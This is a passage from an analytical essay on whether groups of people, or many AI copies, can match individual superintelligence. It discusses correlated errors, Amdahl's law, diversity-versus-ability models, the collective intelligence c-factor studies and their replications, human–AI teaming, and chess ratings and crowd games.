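Real people read the same newspapers and learn the same theories, so they tend to make the same mistakes. One can think of each judge's error as having a part that everyone shares and a part that is the judge's own. If *r* is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the shared part accounts for a fraction *r* of the variance, which is the average squared error when the errors average zero. Averaging over *n* judges divides the variance of the private part by *n* and leaves the shared part alone. The crowd is then as accurate as a smaller number of fully independent judges:

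effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited crowd counts as only ten independent people. The formula applies exactly to averages and only roughly to votes. It makes Condorcet's jury of 101 equivalent to about nine independent jurors, who reach the right verdict about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent jurors.

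If people's errors on some forecast correlate at 0.1, a machine that beats the average forecast of all eight billion people has done little more than beat the average of ten forecasts with independent errors. For questions of this kind, raising the group size *n* in Ngo's (*t*, *n*) measure above about a hundred makes almost no difference.

The formula also applies to many copies of one AI model. Copies have the same training and internal settings, so they probably share many mistakes. If *r* were 0.8, an invented figure, a million copies would count as 1.25 independent judges. Developers usually build some randomness into a model's output, so the copies might still give different answers. Averaging those answers would remove the errors that come from randomness, but not the errors the model learned in training. Giving each copy different documents to read, or adding models from other developers,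 should lower *r*, but only tests of real systems can show by how much.

A high correlation between the copies makes them poor at checking one another's answers. It matters much less when they do different jobs, so a million copies could still translate a million books.

### The best of a very large population

A group can also have every member attempt a problem and then keep the best result. MegaEarth, one of Bostrom's examples of a collective superintelligence, depends heavily on this. It is an imaginary planet with today's means of communication and coordination but a million times our population, about seven quadrillion people. Bostrom supposes that at least one person in every ten billion is a genius of Newton's or Einstein's calibre. MegaEarth would then have at least 700,000 such geniuses alive at once, and he expects its science to advance very quickly.

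If ability follows a normal curve, one person in seven billion scores more than about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, so we should expect Earth's cleverest person to score roughly that high. MegaEarth has a million times as many people, and one person in seven quadrillion scores above about 8.2. The larger population therefore raises the expected top score by about 1.9 standard deviations. The normal curve falls so steeply at its far end that each further step up requires vastly more people than the one before.

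The two figures differ because one counts the people above a fixed level, which grows in proportion to the population, and the other measures the ability of the best person, which grows very slowly. Having 700,000 candidates is an enormous advantage if a problem needs someone as able as Newton who also gets lucky, but if it needs someone twelve standard deviations above the average, MegaEarth will almost certainly fail, as Earth would. Enlarging a population is therefore a very inefficient way to get Bostrom's quality superintelligence.

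But this depends on the normal curve, and nobody has measured enough people to know whether it holds at eight standard deviations. Suppose scientific output instead follows a power law, in which extreme values are much more common, and output twice as high is four times as rare. A million times as many people would then multiply the top output by about a thousand. We also don't know how 1.9 standard deviations translate into discoveries, for the same reasons that make very high IQs uninformative.

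Some readers doubted that MegaEarth would benefit much even from the 700,000. A commenter on the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people. We may now have a thousand times as many trained composers as there were in Mozart's time, but we do not have a thousand composers as great as Mozart. The commenter attributed this to limited attention. Each scientist can read only so many papers, and most readings go to a few authors, so a larger field leaves a larger share of its work unread.

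Others replied that people choose Newton's Europe and Aristotle's Athens as examples because geniuses lived there. They also argued that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries, and that general relativity can be discovered only once. That last point also counts against MegaEarth, because if only a thousand discoveries are within reach of a Newton at a given time, most of the 700,000 will repeat each other's work.

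To keep the best result, a group also needs a way to recognise it. This is easy with a mathematical proof, which other people can check. With a proposed economic policy, the group may have to vote instead, and then the errors its members share affect the result again.

### Dividing the work

When people split a job, the limit comes from the steps that have to wait for one another. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose that a fraction *s* of a task is strictly sequential and that the rest divides perfectly among *n* workers. Compared with one worker, the group finishes faster by a factor of

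speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10% of the task is sequential, ten workers are about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are about 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast. The figures are the same for judges with a correlation of 0.1. Multiplying the top and bottom of Amdahl's formula by *n* gives n / (1 + (n − 1)s), which is the formula for the effective number of judges with *s* in place of *r*. The formulas match because, in both cases, extra members shrink one part of the total and leave the other part unchanged.

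Amdahl's law explains why adding people to a project doesn't always shorten it proportionally. Suppose a project would take one person a hundred years, and 10% of the work must be done sequentially. A hundred people would need almost eleven years instead of one, and would use about 1,090 person-years on a project that one person could finish in 100. Eight billion people would still need ten years. A single worker running at ten thousand times human speed would finish in under four days, because the extra speed also shortens the sequential part.

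Sequential work greatly changes the comparison between two of the bars for superintelligence. Ngo's eight billion people working for one year supply about 27,000 times as many person-years as Genewein and colleagues' 30,000 experts working for ten. But if 10% of each project is sequential, Ngo's group can finish only projects that would take one person up to ten years, while the experts can finish projects that would take one person almost a hundred, even if all eight billion people are as able as the experts. By Amdahl's formula, Ngo's group can finish larger projects than the experts only when less than about four millionths of the work is sequential.

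The law understates the gain from adding members when a group takes on larger projects as it grows. A larger astronomy department can survey more of the sky in the same time instead of finishing the same survey sooner, and most of the extra work is easy to divide. MegaEarth could likewise pursue a million research programmes at once, even if each took as long as it does on Earth.

The law also overestimates the gain because it leaves out the time spent on coordination. Suppose that each member adds meetings and messages that delay everyone by 0.1% of the time one person would need for the task. If 10% of the task is sequential, the fastest group has 30 members and is about six times as fast as one person. A group of 900 takes exactly as long as one person. These figures are invented, but any coordination time that keeps growing with the group eventually cancels the gain. Psychologists use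 the term "process loss" for the gap between what members could achieve together and what they do achieve. Its size has to be measured by experiment.

### Whether varied groups beat able ones

Because splitting up work and communicating take effort, *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast enough single mind could do anything a comparable group could do, at least as well. It considers a possible exception, that groups often include people with different knowledge and approaches, but answers that one fast system could also try different approaches at different times. Still, most actual minds have habits, and a well-known claim about groups concerns how much it helps to combine people whose habits differ.

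Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, found that a team chosen at random from a varied population of capable solvers did better than a team of the best individuals. Their main evidence is a simulation in which a problem is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights, and higher points are better answers. Each solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes, such as 4, 12 and 5. This solver checks the point 4 places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with 12 and 5, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher point. Team members take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until all of them are stuck.

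The result is easy to reproduce. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, ran 1,000 such rings with step sizes from 1 to 12, which allow 1,320 different solvers. A team of the nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.53, and a team of nine random solvers reached 94.82. The random team won 97.6% of the time, but by only about 2%.

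Random groups can outperform groups of the best solvers because the best solvers resemble each other. On one ring, the nine best solvers all used the step sizes 4 and 12, and together they had only five different step sizes. Nine random solvers have, on average, about eleven of the twelve possible step sizes between them, so they can escape from many more of the points where the best solvers would stop. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes the same two effects in general terms. Varied groups explore more possibilities, while experts selected for success at one task tend to search in similar ways. The paper adds that random groups have this advantage only when the landscape is sufficiently rugged and there are many possible search methods.

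Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that solvers never make an answer worse, that each solver fails from at least one starting point, and that some solver can improve any answer that is not yet the best possible. Romaniega gives a small example with four possible answers, *a* to *d*.

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 ends at | Solver 2 ends at | Solver 3 ends at |
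|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 0.5 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 0.75 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

Solver 1 is the best individual, averaging 0.75 against about 0.69 for each of the others. All three together always reach *d*. For example, starting from *a*, Solver 1 moves to *b*, Solver 2 then moves to *c*, and Solver 1 moves to *d*. Ten copies of Solver 1 do no better than one, because where one copy gets stuck, the others do too.

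In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem adds little to its own assumptions, which already imply that the full set of solvers always succeeds and that copies of the best one sometimes fail. She illustrates the rest of the proof with a die whose six faces each stand for a solver. Fifty throws almost certainly include all six solvers, and these throws make up the "random" team. In 10,000 throws, the best solver almost certainly comes up at least fifty times, so the "best" team consists of fifty copies of it. The random team wins because it contains every solver, including the best one. Real teams differ from this model because an employer cannot hire the same applicant more than once, and people working together, such as those painting a house, can divide the work.

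Thompson also found that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it, because two answers might have equal value. Grim and colleagues, citing a response by Page, say a rule about ties easily repairs this. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) replies that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, and that she does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson reads the result more modestly, as a theorem that follows easily from its assumptions but still draws attention to something people had overlooked. A coach picking a relay team should take the fastest runners, but Hong and Page show that logic does not guarantee that choosing the best individuals is always right.

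Romaniega sides with Thompson and adds that the theorem's assumptions imply too much. Under them, a large enough random team would always find the perfect answer, and unanimously, rather than just beating the best individual. The theorem also treats copies oddly. It implies that a hundred copies of a great mathematician would be no more useful than one, though real copies would divide the work. But Romaniega goes too far in saying that no team without Solver 1 could outperform it in the example above. Two weaker solvers can beat the best one if each can get past the points where the other gets stuck. Solvers 2 and 3 get from *a* to *c* by taking turns, and as a pair they average about 0.81, compared with Solver 1's 0.75.

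Thompson seems to be right that the theorem does not explain the simulation. If the highest point can't be reached from the second-highest, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. On a ring of 2,000 points with steps of at most 20, this happens about 99% of the time. Her alternative explanation, that the random team benefits from randomness rather than diversity, is weaker. In her runs, teams with the maximum diversity score did worse than the median random team. But that score only compares lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same step sizes. A team can therefore get the maximum score and still cover fewer step sizes than a random one. According to Grim and colleagues, later work found varied teams that regularly beat random ones.

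Grim and colleagues raise an objection that damages the popular reading of Hong and Page more than any problem with the proof does. The best solvers on a random ring are lucky, whereas a real expert's skill carries over to similar problems, as when an expert on cars' fuel consumption does well with next year's models. All nine of the best solvers on one ring used the step sizes 4 and 12, but none of the best solvers on the next two rings used either. When Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights, success on one landscape began to predict success on another, and teams of experts typically beat more varied teams. The results also depended on how the members worked together and how many methods were available.

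*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from another replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. Taking turns is also only one way to organise a team. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) used simulations and experiments to compare it with having everyone work separately and keeping the best solution. Which method did better depended on the skill of the individuals and the complexity of the problem. Earlier research cited in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* found that diversity matters more than individual ability for numerical estimates, and that the reverse tends to be true for hard technical problems. The first finding is unsurprising given the averaging identity, since numerical errors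 in opposite directions cancel, while the errors in half-right proofs do not.

The nine best people are therefore not necessarily the best team of nine. In principle, the definitions of Ngo and of Genewein and colleagues both cover the best combination of people, but a tester who recruits the top scorers on an individual exam may set the collective baseline lower than either definition requires.

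## Laboratory tests of groups

The top scorers on an individual exam may not make the best team, so testers have to measure teams directly. The review *Collective intelligence in teams* describes two ways to do this. Some researchers give the same groups many different tasks and look for a general ability, which they call the c factor. Others look for synergy by comparing what a group achieves with what its members achieve alone.

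### How to build an intelligence test for groups

The c factor is named after the g factor, or general intelligence, of individuals. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether the same is true of groups.

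The tester first chooses tasks that need different kinds of cooperation. Woolley and colleagues took their tasks from a standard classification, which separates generating ideas, choosing an answer, negotiating, and carrying out a plan. In their first study, groups brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip, and did a typing task.

The tester then scores each group on each task and converts the scores to a common scale. The average group scored about 28 in brainstorming, with a standard deviation of 11, and about 11 on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 3. A group that scored 40 and 14 was therefore about one standard deviation above average on both.

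The next step is factor analysis, which starts from the correlation between each pair of tasks. If groups that are good at puzzles also tend to be good at brainstorming and planning, then one number per group can predict part of its score on every task. The first factor is the weighted sum of task scores that accounts for the most variation between groups, and the second accounts for the most of what remains. A first factor much larger than the second suggests a general ability, while several factors of similar size suggest separate abilities.

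Any set of scores has a first factor, even if the tasks are unrelated, so its size needs interpreting. If *k* tasks all correlate with each other at *r*, the first factor accounts for

share of variance = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The first principal component explains 20% of the variance in groups' scores on five unrelated tasks, and 42% if every pair of tasks correlates at 0.28. Even at that correlation, groups' scores on one task account for only about 8% of the variation in their scores on another.

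Finally, the tester checks whether the factor predicts how well the groups do on a new task, and whether it predicts this better than the members' individual intelligence does. Without this check, the factor might only be a summary of the tasks used to calculate it.

### The original experiments

Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and the first factor accounted for 43% of the variance, compared with 18% for the second. In individual intelligence tests, the first factor typically accounts for 30–50%. The groups' c scores correlated at 0.52 with their results on a new task, a game of checkers against a computer. Those results did not correlate significantly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.18) or the intelligence of its cleverest member (0.13).

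The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and gave similar results. The first factor explained 44% of the variance and the second explained 20%. The new task was to design a building under strict rules. When 63 people did it alone, their intelligence predicted their results, with a correlation of 0.33. When groups did it, c significantly predicted their results, but the members' average intelligence did not.

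Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Three other factors predicted c better. Groups had higher c when their members were more socially sensitive (0.26), which Woolley and colleagues measured with a test that asks people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with a larger share of women also had higher c (0.23), which seemed to be mostly because the women scored higher on the eyes test. The strongest correlation was in the groups that recorded speaking turns with electronic badges, where c was lower when members took turns more unequally (−0.41). Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

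With only 40 groups, the usual formula gives a correlation of 0.52 a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.72, so c might predict checkers performance fairly weakly or very well. The link between speaking turns and c doesn't show which causes which. Equal turns may help a group think, or members may speak more equally when everyone has something useful to say.

*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* warns that many ordinary adults score near the top of the eyes test, which makes it hard to tell them apart. According to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, the test predicts c as well in groups that meet online as in groups that meet face to face. People who communicate by text cannot see each other's eyes, so the test presumably measures something broader than the ability to read faces.

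### Failed replications

Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis describe their 2016 experiment in *'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017). They gave four tasks to 86 groups that communicated through Gmail chat and found no general ability in the groups. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, so a group's score on one task did not predict its scores on the others. The same tasks could detect a general ability in individuals. When 91 people did them alone, their scores produced a general factor, which correlated at 0.32 with a standard intelligence test.

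Barlow and Dennis concluded that c is an ability to work well face to face. That can't be the whole explanation, because other groups that used text chat showed a first factor of the usual size. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) lists 36 such groups, in which the first factor explained 41% of the variance and all the tasks were positively correlated.

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, also found a general factor but explained it mainly by the members' individual IQs, which accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ across their three studies. In Woolley and colleagues' work, members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.15 with c, so it accounted for about 2% of the differences. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the gap. Bates and Gupta used several that are known to measure individual intelligence well, such as filling in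 missing letters, and a group can often do these by adopting the answer of whoever sees it first. Their samples were also small, with 106 groups in all.

The size of the first factor can't settle the matter. Rowe and colleagues' review gives these figures for the studies so far:

| Study | Groups | Tasks | First factor | First factor if tasks were unrelated | Correlations above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
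| Woolley and colleagues, study 1 | 40 | 5 | 43% | 20% | 100% |
| Woolley and colleagues, study 2 | 152 | 5 (10 for some groups) | 44% | 20% (10%) | 93% |
| Barlow and Dennis | 86 | 3 or 4 | 42% | 33% or 25% | 50% |
| Bates and Gupta, study 1 | 26 | 5 | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Bates and Gupta, study 2 | 40 | 5 | 50% | 20% | 100% |

The figures in the fifth column are calculated arithmetically, and chance correlations in a small sample make the real figures higher. Barlow and Dennis's first factor is about as large as Woolley and colleagues', even though half of Barlow and Dennis's correlations were not positive. A small first factor was very unlikely with so few tasks.

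### Criticism of the statistics

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and concluded that the general factor explains little of the variance on many of the tasks. In the first study, for example, the factor had a loading, or correlation, of 0.73 with the visual puzzles and 0.32 with brainstorming. Squaring these loadings shows that the factor explains 53% of the variance on the puzzles but only 10% on brainstorming. The average over all five tasks is 31%, which is lower than the usually quoted 43% because that figure also includes some variation specific to single tasks.

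However, individual intelligence tests may not do much better. Rowe and colleagues made the same calculation for 85 people who took a short IQ test, and the average was 30%. Anyone who rejects c for this reason alone would also have to reject the g factor in that test.

Credé and Howardson also suggested two things that could have inflated the correlations. A few groups that don't try will score badly on every task, which is enough to make the scores correlate. Members' individual abilities could have the same effect, because a group of able people would tend to do well on every task. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data support neither explanation, and that Credé and Howardson had misread the evidence about the individual tasks.

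Members' abilities contribute to how capable a group is, so it is odd to treat them as an artefact when measuring that capability. But the objection matters for the stronger claim that c is something other than the members' intelligence, since that difference would make it worth testing groups instead of people.

Rowe and colleagues tried to settle this by combining the studies that had tested whether c predicted performance on a new task. Across 857 groups, c correlated with performance on the new task at 0.26, half the figure from the checkers game. Members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06, although fewer studies had measured it. Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put the figure for average IQ at 0.28, so the c studies may have used unusual tasks or measured individual IQ poorly.

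The most worrying pattern in the review is that every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors to reproduce the c factor succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed at least partly. Rowe and colleagues counted seven of the nineteen samples as independent. This need not mean that anyone did anything wrong, because the teams used different tasks and most samples were too small to detect the effect reliably. If the true correlation between c and a new task is 0.26, a study of 40 groups has only a 37% chance of finding it, so we should expect several failures even if c is real. But small samples do not explain why every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors succeeded.

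### The pooled analysis and later work

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, replied with far more data, pooling 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the factor accounted for 44% of the variance, almost exactly as in the original study. How the members worked together predicted c best, followed by individual skill and then group composition. Individual skill therefore mattered more here than the 2010 experiments suggested.

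The pooled analysis deals with the problem of small samples but not with that of independence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that it used only studies from the team's own test battery and left out other published tests, most of which had results that conflict with its conclusions. The analysis shows that the tasks in that battery correlate with each other, but not whether a different set of varied tasks would give the same factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro cite a review that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several factors for tasks that involve creativity or conflict.

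In their own experiment, 85 students in 29 groups did five tasks. Two factors fitted the results better than one, though 29 groups are too few to be very confident about the number of factors. The two factors resembled an old distinction in individual testing between knowledge and reasoning. Individual and collective scores both correlated at 0.40 to 0.47 with the students' marks on real group assignments.

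More recently, the original researchers have also moved towards a model with several components. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the data from the same 22 studies. A hierarchical model fitted best, with collective memory, attention and reasoning as separate factors beneath a general one. It fitted especially well for established groups, whose members had had time to get used to each other. Because the data are the same, the reanalysis refines the theory without adding independent evidence for it.

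Some small groups seem to do better than others across a range of tasks. Of the 171 correlations that Rowe and colleagues collected from both sides of the dispute, 95% were positive, though most were below 0.3. Nobody has yet established whether this reflects a single ability, or how far it is separate from the members' intelligence. The most useful next step would be a large study by independent researchers, with several hundred groups, a wide range of tasks and a good IQ test for every member.

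### Groups against their best member

A high c score means that a group did better than other groups, but it doesn't show whether the members should have worked together at all. Answering that requires comparing the group with its own members. A group has weak synergy when it does at least as well as its average member, and strong synergy when it does at least as well as its best member. Strong synergy is hard to achieve, according to *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies*.

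Groups of similar people can do better or worse than their best member, depending on how they reach a decision. Meslec and colleagues (2014), in *When none of us perform better than all of us together*, gave 333 students a common test in which people imagine being stranded on the moon and rank 15 items by how much they would help them survive. The students took the test alone and then in groups of about four. Groups that chose their own way of deciding scored on average one to two and a half points worse than their best member. Groups that had learned by analogy to identify their best member and build on that person's performance scored on average about three points better than that member alone. The standard deviations were nine or ten points, so many groups in each condition went against the trend.

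Groups often fail to use their best member because they don't know who that is. *When confidence and competence collide* (2017) describes how members facing an unfamiliar task have to rely on each other's confidence, which may have little to do with competence. In the moon test, a confident person who overrates the box of matches (there is no air to burn them in) can lead the group to a worse ranking.

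A harder standard is to compare the group with the combined answers of the same number of people working separately. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took an IQ test alone and researchers then selected the most common answer to each question. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, while simulated groups of twelve scored 145. The members never met, so this gain comes entirely from voting. If a real group of twelve discussed the questions and scored 140, it would easily beat its average member but do worse than a vote among the same people without discussion.

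*Collaborative Problem Solving in Mixed Reality* (2024) applied this standard to people who analysed a three-dimensional network together through headsets. The groups did no better than an equal number of people working independently, and making the task harder generally did not change this.

### Process loss in numbers

Measuring process loss requires deciding what the members could have achieved together. Figures in *Are Self-explaining and Coached Problem Solving More Effective When Done by Pairs* (2008) show how much the result depends on that decision. Pairs of students took an average of 80 seconds per correct step, and students working alone took 101. The paper defines process loss as a group being slower than individuals, so it concludes that the pairs had none.

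If individual students' times follow a normal curve with the paper's standard deviation of about 20 seconds, the faster of two randomly chosen students would take about 90 seconds on average. By the same figures, two students working on different problems would together produce a correct step every 51 seconds.

| Who is working | Seconds per correct step |
|---|---|
| One student, on average | 101 |
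| The faster of two students working alone (estimate) | 90 |
| A pair working together | 80 |
| Two students on different problems, counted together | 51 |

The pair probably finishes a single problem sooner than its faster member would alone, which is strong synergy. But it finishes only 63% as many problems as its members could separately, a process loss of 37%. Both measures are valid, but when a machine has to beat a group, the choice between them changes the collective baseline by more than half.

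### When harder tasks favour groups

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues wanted a task they could make harder without changing anything else, so they chose room assignment. Participants assign students to rooms. Each student benefits differently from each room, and rules restrict the placements, for example by forbidding two particular students from being neighbours. Adding students, rooms and rules makes the puzzle more complex, and the hardest version had 18 rules. *Better together*, a follow-up that used the same kind of puzzle, had a difficult version with nine students, six rooms and eight rules, and participants rated its mental effort at only about 5 out of 9.

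On the most complex puzzles, groups were as fast as their fastest member. The University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform* reports that the quality of their solutions fell, but their gain in speed more than made up for it, so they were more efficient than their most efficient member. They did not have this advantage on simple puzzles, where the time they spent coordinating outweighed the benefit of sharing the work. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest this difference could explain why earlier experiments on synergy disagreed.

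An efficiency measure of this kind favors finishing early and doesn't account for the number of people in the group. Suppose the best individual scores 95 points in ten minutes and a group of three scores 90 in eight. The group is more efficient per minute, with 11.25 points to the individual's 9.5. But it scores only 3.75 points per person-minute, and its solution is worse. A hospital that needs a workable rota by noon should use the group, but if it has a month to find the best possible rota, it should probably ask several people to work separately and keep the best result. MIT Sloan reports similar advice from Almaatouq, who says the choice should depend on the task's complexity and how managers evaluate the result.

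Most laboratory tasks are simple because participants have only an hour or two and no training. If groups gain more as tasks get harder, laboratory studies tend to exaggerate process loss. The headset experiment gives reason to doubt that this always happens. The results may differ because people can divide up a room plan more easily than a network that everyone has to look at as a whole, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

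### Keeping a design alive

These experiments all end once the group has solved a problem. Groups also have to preserve solutions, and being larger may help with that too. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex and colleagues (2013) had people in groups of different sizes learn to make things in a computer game. Groups of every size preserved a simple design, but larger groups were better at preserving and improving a complex one.

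A simple model shows why group size would matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that each learner has a 50% chance of copying a complex design correctly, and that the group keeps the design as long as one learner succeeds. A group of two loses the design 25% of the time, and a group of eight loses it about 0.4% of the time. A simple design that people copy correctly 99% of the time survives almost equally well in both groups. The larger group's advantage depends on learners recognising the best copy, which is easy in a game that displays everyone's score.

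A c score does not measure this kind of group ability, since a group can solve puzzles quickly and still forget everything by the following week. The ability is closer to what an institution does when it trains new staff. A game that lasts about an hour can't establish how well real populations keep their techniques, and the evidence from island tool kits has its own difficulties.

### People together with AI

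The same comparisons apply when one member of the group is a machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, so it did not show what is called strong synergy in human groups. Combinations tended to lose on decisions, such as spotting a fake review, and did better on tasks that involve creating something. Adding the AI usually helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

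This resembles the problem with the confident speaker. To benefit from an AI system, a person has to know when it is right, which is hard for someone who is worse at the task. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence by the point at which people add virtually nothing. On some narrow decisions, the people in these experiments were already past that point.

These findings date from 2024, and the experiments used even older systems. Today's systems are better than people at more tasks, so if this pattern holds, the human member would lower the result in more cases. But today's systems can also explain their answers and ask questions, unlike a program that only prints a probability, so people may find it easier to tell when to overrule them. The old averages are a poor guide to which effect is larger.

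Newer evidence on teams made up only of AI agents agrees with the studies of people. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave such teams the moon test and two similar exercises from human psychology. The teams consistently did at least as well as their average member but failed to match their best one. In a version about survival at sea, each agent had useful information about different items, so no single member was the expert. The team still did worse than one agent that had all the information. A thousand AI agents that share their knowledge badly may therefore be less capable as a group than one would expect from their number. Evaluators should test the team itself on such tasks rather than multiply its members' scores.

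### What kind of scale this is

A c score, like an IQ, measures position within a population, in this case the groups in one study. Woolley and colleagues set the average at 0, and in their first study the worst group scored −2.67 and the best 1.56. As with IQ, ratios between scores are meaningless. If the next study recruits more capable groups, the same performance gets a lower score. Even the order of two groups can change if the tester replaces brainstorming with another puzzle, because the tasks correlate weakly.

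The raw results, such as seconds per correct step or the number of puzzles solved, can be compared as ratios, so they are more useful for comparing groups with individuals or machines. A tester could give a machine the same tasks and report that it solved a room plan in a tenth of the time a group of three needed. This result would hold only for room plans and for groups of that size with those tools.

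These tests also cover a very small part of the range between one adult and all of humanity. A group of three that works for five hours puts in 15 person-hours. Genewein and colleagues' 30,000 experts put in 300,000 person-years, or 40 million times as much at 2,000 working hours a year. A research field can also replace members who leave, train specialists for years, publish its results and drop a method that has failed. A group of strangers in a laboratory can do almost none of this, so its c score gives no basis for predicting how an institution would perform.

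## Contests that score individuals, crowds and machines together

Chess and forecasting contests can involve thousands of people working for weeks, which no laboratory experiment has done. They also score one person, a large crowd and a machine on the same scale, so the gaps between their scores can be measured.

### What an Elo rating predicts

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each chess player a number. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player should average

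expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives the stronger player 0.76. With a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The stronger player should drop about one point in a hundred games, perhaps through two draws.

After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the gap between the actual and the expected score. With a multiple of 10, a player rated 800 points above the opponent gains 0.1 points for a win but loses 4.9 for a draw.

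The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so Elo is an interval scale, and a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. The system also assumes that rating differences add up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A should score an average of 0.91 per game against C. A and C can test this by playing each other, a check that IQ lacks.

### Why human and engine ratings do not line up

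Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating so far, 2882, in 2014, according to FlowingData's *Magnus Carlsen chess match against the wisdom of crowds* (2025). The strongest chess engines are rated above 3500 on separate lists published by engine testers. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from theirs gives a lead of more than 600 points, which under the rating formula means that Carlsen at his peak rating would score less than 3% against a top engine.

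Chess engines are clearly stronger than people. Hartmann (2023), in *L'Affaire Niemann*, an article about cheating, says that a phone running the engine Stockfish can defeat anyone alive. But ratings don't reliably measure the size of the lead, because they come only from games within a pool, and top engines hardly ever play rated games against people. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating would leave all predictions about games between engines unchanged, but it would increase their apparent lead over Carlsen by 300. Engines also play under different conditions from people, with fixed hardware and often with openings that the testers choose.

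A match between a person and an engine would connect their rating pools, but a one-sided match gives a poor estimate of the gap between them. If the person lost all 100 games, the result would show only that the gap is probably above 600 points, because someone with a 3% chance of winning each game would still lose all 100 about one time in twenty. The gap could be 700 points or 1,700. A better method uses a series of weaker engines, each about 200 points above the last, with the person playing the weakest ones. The tester then adds up the gaps, which is reliable only if rating gaps can be added over such a long range.

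### Two games against the world

Crowds have also played world champions. Microsoft (1999) hosted the best-known of these games, in which anyone with an internet connection could vote on the crowd's moves against Garry Kasparov. In the largest, which Chess.com organised in 2025, 143,000 players held Magnus Carlsen to a draw (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*).

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 |
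|---|---|---|
| People in the crowd | More than 58,000 | More than 143,000 |
| Starting position | Standard | Semi-random ("Freestyle") |
| Voting | 24 hours per move, most votes wins | 24 hours per move, most votes wins |
| Advisers | Four players aged 14 to 19 | Five coaches |
| Chess engines | Both sides used them | Site rules banned them |
| Result | Kasparov won in 62 moves | Draw in 32 moves |

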